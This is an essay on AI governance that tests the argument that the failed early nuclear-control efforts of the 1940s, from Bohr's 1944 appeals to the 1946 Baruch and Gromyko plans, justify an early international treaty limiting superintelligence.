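# The missed nuclear opportunity as an argument for early AI treaties

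## The argument from a missed nuclear opportunity, and the history behind it

In the 1940s scientists, officials and diplomats tried several times to prevent a nuclear arms race by agreement. Every attempt failed, and by the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. Some advocates of international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) make a missed-opportunity argument from this history. They argue that early control of nuclear weapons was possible, that governments missed the chance, and that governments should therefore act early on AI.

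The activist Rufo Guerreschi makes the argument plainly in his May 2024 essay *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* He begins with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous atomic activity under one international authority. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the two sides never agreed. In Guerreschi's telling, an arms race, the Cold War and a series of near-disasters followed. He calls the plan's failure "humanity's greatest missed opportunity" to found a peaceful and secure world, and proposes a similar authority for AI. Two months later he convened a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. "We aim to succeed where it didn't," he writes of the 1946 plan in an appeal for funds.

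Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Scientists foresaw the atomic bomb, and the danger it would bring, before anyone had built one.
2. An agreement to control it was possible before rival states had it.
3. Leaders failed to make that agreement.
4. An arms race followed, which the agreement would have prevented or at least restrained.
5. AI is now at the same early point: people can foresee a dangerous form of it that nobody has yet built.
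6. Governments should therefore conclude a treaty on AI first, before that form exists.

The dangerous form of AI in this argument is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. The treaty in step 6 is a preventive AI treaty, which limits a capability before anyone has it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft text for one such treaty, with commentary.

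Advocates seldom state all six steps, and they emphasize different ones. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, emphasizes the arms race. It lists the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders in 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly took for an attack in 1995, and presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to all of them. An arms race did follow the failed talks, but the inference that their failure caused it is rather quick. A signed agreement might also have broken down, through cheating or through a crisis such as the Korean War, which began in 1950.

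Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, bases his case more on timing. In the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that governments can monitor a ban on superintelligence today because building advanced AI requires scarce chips and data centres large enough to see from space. He fears that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible. This reason to act early would hold even if the 1940s had offered no chance to control nuclear weapons.

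Some critics reject the premise of the comparison in step 5. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, denies that present systems are nearing the point where they could escape human control, and warns that a ban could deprive the world of new vaccines and other protections. Readers who accept this reply can reject the comparison without deciding what Stalin would have signed.

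The argument has found a larger audience in 2026, mainly because people inside the AI industry have begun asking for a slower pace. On 9 July Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Asked the next day about a slowdown or stricter rules, President Trump answered "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him. On 29 September Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, described the nuclear comparison as "now ubiquitous" in talk about AI. She also shows that it is used to argue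 for faster AI development. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

### International control and the events of 1944 to 1955

In the 1940s, negotiators used "international control" to mean placing atomic weapons, materials and plants under an international agreement or body. The phrase covered very different arrangements. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946. Some relied chiefly on states exchanging information and admitting inspectors. But the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American study of March 1946, concluded that inspection and policing would not be enough, and proposed that an international agency take over the world's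 uranium and thorium from the mine onwards (*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, 2026). The claim that "a deal on international control was possible" therefore means little unless it specifies the deal, since a government might have agreed to exchange scientific papers but refused to hand over its mines.

The talks took place during the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until August 1949. The monopoly gave American leaders something to offer, but Soviet leaders had reason to distrust the offer, since a plan that stopped Soviet work at once and removed American bombs later would have preserved the American lead in the meantime. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing sense among prominent American officials that their country could and should keep the bomb to itself.

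The sides also disagreed over verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, and over fifty years of practice in carrying them out. The negotiators of 1946 had none of this experience. They also had no satellites, so checking on the Soviet Union meant sending foreign inspectors into the country.

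The other was the veto in the United Nations Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or military action, but any one of its five permanent members (then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can block a decision by voting against it. Guerreschi blames the veto for the failure of 1946, and he proposes to begin an AI treaty in an assembly where no state has a veto, modelled on the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787. This explanation seems incomplete. Outvoting the Soviet Union would have left it outside the agreement with its own bomb project under way, and Guerreschi grants that the approval of all five powers may eventually be essential. The veto also created an enforcement problem that was harder to solve, because a permanent member that broke the agreement could block its own punishment. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto in such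 cases, while the Soviet counterproposal kept it.

Three episodes from these years recur in writing about AI. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the American and British leaders to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). In January 1950 President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, then called the superbomb, although the scientists of the General Advisory Committee (1949) had advised against it.

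| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bohr sets out his case for openness in a memorandum to President Roosevelt |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly sets up the UNAEC to work out international control |
| March 1946 | The US government releases the Acheson–Lilienthal Report |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan; Andrei Gromyko replies with the Soviet one |
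| 31 December 1946 | The UNAEC approves the American plan, which the Soviet Union opposes in the Security Council |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, which Truman makes public on 23 September |
| 30 October 1949 | The General Advisory Committee reports against building the superbomb |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that work on the superbomb will go on |
| June 1950 | Bohr repeats his appeal in an open letter to the United Nations |
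| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests its first full-scale thermonuclear device |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that draws part of its force from fusion |
| July 1955 | The philosopher Bertrand Russell reads out a statement by leading scientists on the danger of the hydrogen bomb |

The "early point" differs across these episodes. When Bohr wrote in 1944, no country had an atomic bomb. When Baruch spoke in 1946, one country had it and had used it twice. In the autumn of 1949, nobody had a superbomb, but two hostile states had atomic bombs and good reason to fear each other. A preventive AI treaty would come before the capability exists, so 1944 and 1949 are the closer matches in timing, but Guerreschi and ControlAI both take their model from 1946.

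The lesson also depends on which episode is chosen. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* treats the rejection of international control and the building of the hydrogen bomb as one American mistake, and argues that the same "critical window" is open for AI. Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, evidently takes a more favorable view of how the nuclear case turned out.

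### Three claims about the past

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument, that a deal was possible and that leaders failed to make it, contain three historical claims. They need different evidence and support different conclusions about AI.

(a) *A deal was available.* This means that both the United States and the Soviet Union would have accepted and then kept some set of terms. This counterfactual is the hardest of the three claims to establish because it depends on the intentions of two governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment's short account, Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty or preserved the American advantage even briefly, and Truman and Baruch would not compromise.

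If (a) were true, it would give advocates of early AI treaties the case they most want, one in which rivals could have contained a new weapon before the race for it began. But it would be only one case, and the containment never happened. The commentary to the 2025 draft agreement treats a precedent as evidence that states can put a plan into effect, not that the plan will work. The Baruch Plan never took effect, so it cannot serve as a precedent even in that limited sense, and its value to the argument depends entirely on what could have happened.

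(b) *Nobody seriously tested whether a deal was available.* This claim is about what governments did, so historians can check it against letters, instructions and minutes. It could be true even if no deal could have succeeded. A public proposal is a poor test if the side making it expects a refusal or will not change the terms, and a refusal of one plan is weak evidence about another. The summary of *International Control of Powerful Technology* gives some reason to suspect that the claim is true. It finds that radical schemes won broad support in these years, but that such support can be "tenuous and cynical".

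If (b) were true, the lesson for AI would be that governments should ask their rivals whether they would accept an agreement. Let *p* be the chance that a rival would accept worthwhile terms, *V* the gain from an agreement and *C* the expected loss from asking. Asking makes sense when *pV* is greater than *C*. If the gain is a thousand times the loss, a chance of one in five hundred is enough. The loss is not always small, though, because a government that asks may reveal how far ahead or behind it is, and one that halts its own work while it waits for an answer may lose a lead. So (b) supports serious exploratory talks, but it does not by itself support stopping work in the hope that they succeed.

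(c) *Avoidable errors made a deal less likely.* This claim is comparative and needs the least evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Baruch Plan's loss of support to rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Leaders could have done something about the secrecy and the manoeuvring, but much less about the other two. However, claim (c) would be true even if better conduct had only raised the chance of agreement from 2 per cent to 4, which would still have left failure almost certain. The claim supports advice on how to negotiate, such as whom to send and how much to keep secret, which is useful to anyone who has already decided to seek an AI treaty but gives little reason to expect one.

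Advocates tend to prove (c), or sometimes (b), and then draw a conclusion that only (a) would justify. Blunders in the diplomacy of 1946 are easy to find, but showing that one of them prevented an agreement requires evidence that the other side would otherwise have accepted.

The record could even count against moving early. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. If such agreements require these conditions, the 1940s were too early, and the case for an early AI treaty has to rest on other grounds, such as Miotti's point that monitoring will only get harder.

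## Bohr's appeals for openness, 1944 and 1950

Niels Bohr joined the atomic bomb project late, after escaping from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He went to England at the British government's invitation and learned there how far Britain and the United States had got. He soon began to worry about what would follow the war. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) explained that he had wanted "early consultations between the nations allied in the war" on how to protect themselves jointly from the new weapon. According to the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), he wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin officially about the bomb project, in the hope of preventing a nuclear arms race. The bulletin cites Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) as the fullest account.

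### The approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr had no authority to negotiate for anyone, so he depended on intermediaries. The most important was Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt. Bohr wrote in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) that Frankfurter gave him a confidential message to take to London: Roosevelt saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the project, and hoped that he and Churchill would find a way to handle it together.

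According to the blogger johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*, Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then, on 16 May 1944, gave him half of the promised hour. Churchill made it clear that he had no interest in approaching the Soviet Union. The letter Bohr sent him six days later is oddly timid. Bohr spent most of it praising the project and the harmony between British and American scientists. He did mention two technical facts with political consequences: the work had taken much less effort than people might have expected, and the scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the material. He wrote that these facts bore on "an eventual competition" and on the problem of control, but he left the judgment to the statesmen. He did not ask Churchill to do anything or mention the Soviet Union, although he wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb.

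Bohr was plainer with Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which Frankfurter passed on. He warned that without timely agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than a permanent danger to everyone. He wanted an initiative to forestall "a fateful competition", as quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Niels Bohr*. He expected other nations to welcome it and to cooperate in enforcing strict controls, provided they could share in the industrial uses of atomic energy. Roosevelt met him for an hour and a half on 26 August and offered words of support.

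The support lasted about three weeks. On 18 and 19 September Churchill visited Roosevelt at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State. *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) records three decisions they made there. They rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about tube alloys, the British code name for the bomb project, with a view to an international agreement. They agreed that their two countries would keep working together after the defeat of Japan. They also decided that officials should look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

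Bohr had proposed confidential talks among allies, but the first decision concerned informing the world, which would have meant publishing the secret in the middle of a war. Churchill, at least, seems to have believed Bohr wanted this. On 20 September he complained to his adviser Lord Cherwell that Bohr was "a great advocate of publicity" and "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Churchill also disliked Bohr's correspondence with Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist and old friend who had written in October 1943 to offer Bohr's family a refuge. The physicist Yuri Smirnov, in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, calls the offer purely humanitarian but thinks the letters fed Churchill's suspicions.

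Roosevelt's reasons are less clear. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, met him at the White House on 22 September. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) noted that Frankfurter had told the president he was worried about how the project would be handled after the war, and that Roosevelt "apparently professed ignorance of what Frankfurter was talking about". Less than a month earlier, Roosevelt had discussed the same subject with Bohr for an hour and a half. He may have been concealing that conversation from Bush, or Frankfurter and Bohr may have mistaken politeness for agreement. There is little sign that anyone in Washington weighed the proposal before the president turned it down. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of his agreement with Churchill, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the British for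 a photocopy.

### The case for telling Stalin early

Bohr made his argument in several letters and memoranda. It begins with the fact that the basic physics was no secret. Scientists in many countries had worked out before the war how to release the energy of the atom, and Bohr warned Roosevelt that Russian physicists would probably be at work on the same problems. The Americans' advantage was in engineering, which other countries could acquire too. In March 1945 Bohr wrote that simpler methods of production might soon put enormous destructive power within reach of any nation with great industrial resources.

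The American lead would therefore run out whatever anyone did, and secrecy would do harm in the meantime. Bohr wrote in 1948 that barriers between countries had distorted each side's view of the other's motives and increased distrust. Similarly, a wartime ally who discovers that his partners have hidden a decisive weapon from him will wonder whom they mean to use it against. If they tell him early, they give up part of an advantage they would lose anyway and may gain some of the trust that any system of control would need.

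This argument depends heavily on timing. Telling Stalin about the bomb before it was ready would have meant confiding in an ally. After Hiroshima he did not need to be told, and an American offer to discuss the bomb could easily look like an attempt to exploit it.

The Soviet test of 1949 bore out the prediction about the lead. The claim about trust is much weaker. Bohr's hopes seem to have come from the success of international science before the war and from the size of the common danger, neither of which is much evidence about Stalin's government. Soviet scientists did not make Soviet policy. Kapitsa sat on the committee that ran the Soviet bomb project, but he complained to Stalin in November 1945 about its head, the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, and was off the committee by the end of December.

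An official disclosure would also have raised the awkward question of whether Soviet scientists could see the work, and Bohr did not say how Roosevelt and Churchill should answer it. Announcing the project and then refusing all details might have caused more resentment than keeping quiet.

### From a disclosure to an open world

Bohr asked for more over time. In a March 1945 memorandum he proposed that scientific discoveries be open to everyone and that every major technical enterprise, "industrial as well as military", be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. Five days after Hiroshima he published the essence of his views in *The Times*, without mentioning his secret diplomacy. In May 1948 he suggested to the US secretary of state that America offer the Soviet Union immediate mutual openness. When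 this also failed, he made his case public in the open letter of 9 June 1950, quoting his earlier memoranda to show how long he had been making it.

By then, Bohr meant much more by "openness" than telling an ally about a weapon. He wanted "common knowledge about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country". Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in 1964 that Bohr "made this quite absolute". As Oppenheimer remembered it, Bohr did not want to abolish privacy, but anything that might threaten the world's security would in principle have to be open to the world. johnw quotes this recollection in *bohr sees a second chance and ups*.

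In 1950 Bohr refused to support a ban on nuclear weapons that came before the openness needed to check it. Supporters of the Stockholm appeal, a petition to abolish nuclear weapons, had encouraged him to join them. NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* quotes Finn Aaserud, the director of the Niels Bohr Archive in Copenhagen, as saying that Bohr "strongly objected" and insisted that any approach must start from a full exchange of information.

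However, he left most of the practical questions unanswered:

- **Stages.** Bohr thought that the countries which had pioneered the technology should make the first offer, because they had valuable information to give. He did not say what they should reveal first, or what they should receive before revealing more.
- **Verification.** He left the methods to experts whom governments would appoint, and did not explain what would happen if a state kept inspectors out of a factory.
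- **Existing weapons.** The open letter contains no plan for the atomic bombs that both sides had by 1950.
- **Raw materials.** He wanted safeguards against anyone assembling the active material into an explosive, but did not say who should own or guard the uranium mines, which became central to American planning in 1946.

Bohr omitted some of this on purpose. He believed that the negotiations at the United Nations had failed for lack of confidence, and that a "decisive initial step towards openness" had to come before agreement on the details. This is a reasonable explanation of why the talks had stalled, but the step he proposed was one of the hardest things to ask of the Soviet Union. The United States had published an official account of how it made the bomb, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. To match full American openness, Stalin would have had to admit foreigners to military plants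 that his government kept almost entirely secret. Formally equal terms would have required the Soviet Union to give up far more than the United States.

A Russian translation of Bohr's open letter first appeared in October 1985, according to *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985). Between 1986 and 1989 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, helped to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. Frank von Hippel argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025) that this made it easier to end the arms race. That would partly vindicate Bohr, although the openness came about forty years after his appeals and on the initiative of a different Soviet leadership.

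### What Moscow already knew

Soviet intelligence had already obtained the secret that Roosevelt and Churchill were guarding. During the war Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project from 1943, received detailed intelligence about the American work and wrote assessments of it for his superiors. In the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, the historian David Holloway describes about 300 pages of documents on atomic espionage that the KGB, the Soviet security service, later released to a Russian institute. The documents included a report on the design of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. The report drew on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, and Kurchatov based the first Soviet bomb on it.

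Stalin already knew the atomic bomb project existed, which strengthens one part of Bohr's case. The main objection to telling Stalin was that it would give away an advantage, but telling him only that the project existed would have given away almost nothing.

It also weakens the case, because Stalin would have learned almost nothing new about the project. He already had reason to distrust allies who were hiding the work from him, and an announcement in late 1944 could not have undone the years of silence. He could, however, have learned something about their intentions. Roosevelt and Churchill believed that they had a secret to give up. If Stalin knew that they believed this, an official disclosure would have shown him that they were willing to give it up to gain his trust, even though the information was no longer new to him. But he might equally have concluded that his spies had forced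 them to disclose it.

In November 1945 Beria reported to Stalin that Bohr was "a staunch supporter of the international exchange of scientific achievements", and that this had given the Soviet security services grounds for sending agents to question him. The agents were an intelligence colonel named Vasilevsky, the physicist Yakov Terletsky and an interpreter. They brought a letter of introduction that Kapitsa had written at Beria's insistence. A Danish professor first asked Bohr for a confidential meeting. Bohr refused to meet anyone secretly, told Danish, British and American intelligence about the approach, and, by his son Aage's account, kept Aage in the room as a witness.

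At two meetings, on 14 and 16 November, Terletsky asked Bohr 22 questions that Kurchatov and his colleagues had prepared. Smirnov compared the answers with the Smyth Report and found almost nothing that it had not already made public. When Terletsky asked how many neutrons a splitting atom gives off, Bohr replied "more than 2" and declined to be more exact. The precise figure was still secret in the United States, though physicists had published a close estimate before the war. Bohr also said, probably out of caution, that he had never visited an American plant, although his letter to Churchill had called the "gigantic production machinery" an unforgettable experience for anyone who saw it.

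The former Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov claimed in 1994 that Bohr had helped fix a faulty Soviet reactor. Veterans of the project told Smirnov that there was no reactor to fix, since they began preparing to build the first one only in 1946.

When Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, Bohr said the only one was international control over all countries. He added that any country without the secret could quickly discover it for itself. Smirnov regards this as the mission's only real success, because Beria sent the answers to Stalin and so delivered the message that Roosevelt and Churchill had refused to send. But a message from a private scientist in a secret police file committed no government to anything. It also can't show how Stalin would have answered an official approach in 1944, when the bomb did not yet exist and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union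 were still fighting a common enemy.

### Bohr in the debate over AI

Writers on AI have drawn on Bohr as well as Baruch, including Ashutosh Jogalekar in an essay on an AI treaty. The AI Futures Project's proposal to make AI research public clearly resembles Bohr's idea of an open world. The University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025* (2025), held for the 75th anniversary of the open letter, included artificial intelligence and the legitimate limits of openness among its topics.

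Bohr's request of 1944 has no exact counterpart in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states guarded nuclear technology closely, whereas AI is more public and international, and private companies do most of the development. The Chinese government already knows that American companies are trying to build more powerful systems. But a company or government could still disclose how capable its unreleased systems are, what it plans to do with them and how it keeps them under control.

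Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the main reason to be wary of going further. It does not discuss Bohr, but it bears directly on the idea that sharing knowledge makes everyone safer. If all developers have the same algorithms and source code, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will find it harder to stop. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead will fall behind if its rivals don't do the same. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without those measures.

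Bohr thought of a lead as a temporary advantage that its owner might as well trade for something lasting. Bostrom argues that a lead also gives a careful developer time to take precautions, a use Bohr did not consider. His point is a serious objection to publishing AI research to build trust.

Bostrom still favors some kinds of openness. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", so long as it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how its leaders govern it, since rivals who expect to benefit from another's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects because it helps society prepare but may also spur competitors on. The modest disclosure Bohr wanted in 1944 looks fairly safe by these standards, because it concerned the existence of a project and the intentions behind it.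 Bohr's later demand for universal access to scientific discoveries is much closer to what Bostrom warns against.

Bohr, however, proposed sharing the science only together with international control of the factories, so that nobody could use the knowledge in secret. Bostrom mostly considers openness without such an agreement. The comparable proposal for AI would be to share research only once states could monitor one another's compute, the chips and data centres that advanced AI requires. If the research were published first and the monitoring never followed, the result would be the crowded race that Bostrom describes.

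### Which claims the episode supports

Bohr's story is strong evidence for claim (b), that nobody seriously tested whether a deal was available. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill refused in writing even to raise the subject, after misdescribing what Bohr had proposed. The refusal looks worse in hindsight because, given Soviet espionage, asking would have risked so little that even a small chance of success could have justified it. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know this, and their caution is easier to defend given what they believed at the time. Their beliefs do not make the investigation of Bohr easier to defend.

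The episode gives some support to claim (c), that avoidable errors made a deal less likely. Churchill did not have to treat Bohr's diplomatic suggestion as a security threat, and Roosevelt could have asked his advisers to study it. But these errors reduced the chance of agreement only if an early approach would have influenced Stalin, and the espionage record gives some reason to doubt that it would have influenced him much.

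The episode provides almost no evidence for claim (a), that a deal was available. Bohr proposed a way to begin a conversation but did not draft terms that Stalin could have accepted or refused. An advocate of an early AI treaty can reasonably cite him as a reason to approach a rival while there is still little to lose by doing so, but has to turn to 1946 for a concrete offer and a Soviet reply.

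## The Baruch Plan of 1946: what the United States offered

The United States set out its offer in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, and Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations in June. Baruch's changes made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, and critics who think the United States wasted a chance usually blame them. But some of what the Soviets disliked most was already in the March version, and the two principles the sides fought over came from a bargain made in December 1945.

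### The bargain at Moscow

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, met the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow that December. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he had earlier taken a harder line and became more cooperative when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, then surprised him by accepting his proposal for a UN commission, the future UNAEC, with one change. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they agreed that the General Assembly should create the commission but insisted that it answer to the Security Council "in matters affecting security". The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while the United States could usually count on a majority in the Assembly.

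In exchange, the Soviets accepted the American principle that the commission would work by stages, completing each one before it began the next. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, treats the two concessions as a trade. Each government left Moscow with the principle it would defend throughout 1946, but the two had not agreed on how to apply either one. The ministers' agreement was stricter than the State Department draft that Byrnes took to the conference, which would have let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete.

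### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

Back in Washington, Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out an American policy. The committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, their chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer provided the expertise in physics, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In his foreword to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), Byrnes credited the work mainly to these five.

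The consultants rejected a system based on inspection alone, partly because most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb. If governments ran their own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material through every step and judge what each government meant to do with it. This would take many inspectors who knew the field as well as the scientists they were watching, and good scientists would not want to be policemen. They also expected so many foreign inspectors to cause friction, and thought Americans would find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. Above all, they believed rival national programmes would create fears too strong for any police system to contain.

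They therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separated bomb-grade uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do research, including on weapons, so that no government could find a new way to make a bomb before the Authority knew of it.

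Under this scheme, a government that opened a uranium mine would break the agreement whatever it planned to do with the ore, so nobody would have to judge its intentions. Mining comes early in the long process of making a bomb, so other governments would have time to respond. The Authority would still need inspectors, mainly to keep track of raw materials, but the consultants thought a secret programme large enough to be a threat would involve too many difficult operations to hide.

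Governments and companies would still do the work that the consultants considered safe. They could run research reactors, make radioactive materials and generate electricity under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", meaning contaminated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

The consultants also had to plan for the Authority's collapse. If it had built all its plants in the United States, a collapse would have immediately restored the American monopoly. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that no government would gain a decisive lead if each seized what was on its own soil. This clever design made the agreement less dangerous to join by limiting what any member would lose if it failed. But the balance would exist only once the Authority had built plants in other countries. Until then, every operating plant would be in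 the United States, and the consultants told American readers, as a point in the plan's favour, that a breakdown would leave their country ahead.

The plan dealt with American bombs late in its sequence. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, and the United States would hand over information and plants as the Authority became ready to use them. Acheson's covering letter, which Wu quotes, made clear that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the letter left the timing to the president and Congress.

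Two of the consultants' technical assumptions proved wrong. Nobody found a reliable way to denature fuel, and prospectors later discovered uranium in places no one had expected in 1946. An Authority that began work in 1947 would have had to take back some of the activities it had licensed as safe and monitor far more territory than its designers imagined.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, largely because the Senate trusted him. Congress was then debating how tightly to guard atomic information, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 had strengthened the case for secrecy. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after he pledged in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. The choice was sensible, because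 any treaty would need the Senate's approval. But Baruch had not written the plan, and he resented being treated as a "messenger boy" for those who had.

Baruch staffed his delegation with bankers and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers, but they refused, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him.

Baruch's largest addition was punishment. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out of their report, but he told the United Nations on 14 June that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and listed offences beginning with possession of a bomb. He knew that the ultimate penalty might be war. To make punishment certain, he proposed removing the veto over penalties for atomic offences.

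He also gave the Authority a smaller role. Searls told him that the Authority could not manage all the world's uranium, and mining companies lobbied him against international ownership. In Baruch's version the Authority would still own or manage activities that endangered world security, but mines could stay in national or private hands under its "dominion", a vague term for control that varied from place to place. The Authority would own the uranium and thorium once miners had extracted them. Elsewhere it would license and inspect rather than own. Baruch thus relied more on inspection, which the consultants had tried to minimize, and he asked that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country.

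Zaidi and Dafoe say Baruch's plan was also more hawkish because he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. But Wu shows that the consultants had already called control over raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". A Soviet official who objected to opening the country's mines to foreigners before the Americans gave up anything would have had the same objection to the consultants' proposal in March.

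The common view that Baruch spoiled a generous report is only partly right. According to the Department of Energy, he made just one major change, on enforcement. Baruch also judged some matters better than the scientists did. He warned the United Nations that the public had overestimated denaturing, and Searls's doubts about controlling every source of uranium look reasonable given the later discoveries.

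### The Gromyko Plan and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the American order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months. They would then work out how to verify compliance.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
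|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns and runs them | States or companies may run them under the Authority's "dominion" | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
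| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage, with no date | The United States gives them up once controls work, with no date | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Checking | The Authority runs the dangerous work and inspects the rest | The same, with more reliance on inspection and a right of free access | A committee proposes methods after the ban |
| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, possibly including war | Each state punishes violators under its own laws; a committee studies sanctions |
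| Veto | Left open | Does not apply to punishment | Applies throughout |

Gromyko's proposal was closer to a set of principles than a working plan. It would have required each government to punish its own citizens for atomic offences, which would have helped little if the government itself was the offender. It also did not cover the material inside the bombs. When the Soviet Union again proposed destroying the weapons in 1947, the American delegate pointed out that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, which would remain after the bomb mechanism was destroyed and could be used in new weapons. The two delegations could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

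The talks changed little after June. In July Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then turned to technical questions, and in October a scientific committee reported that it found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called even this conclusion hypothetical, because the committee had based it on limited information, most of it from the United States.

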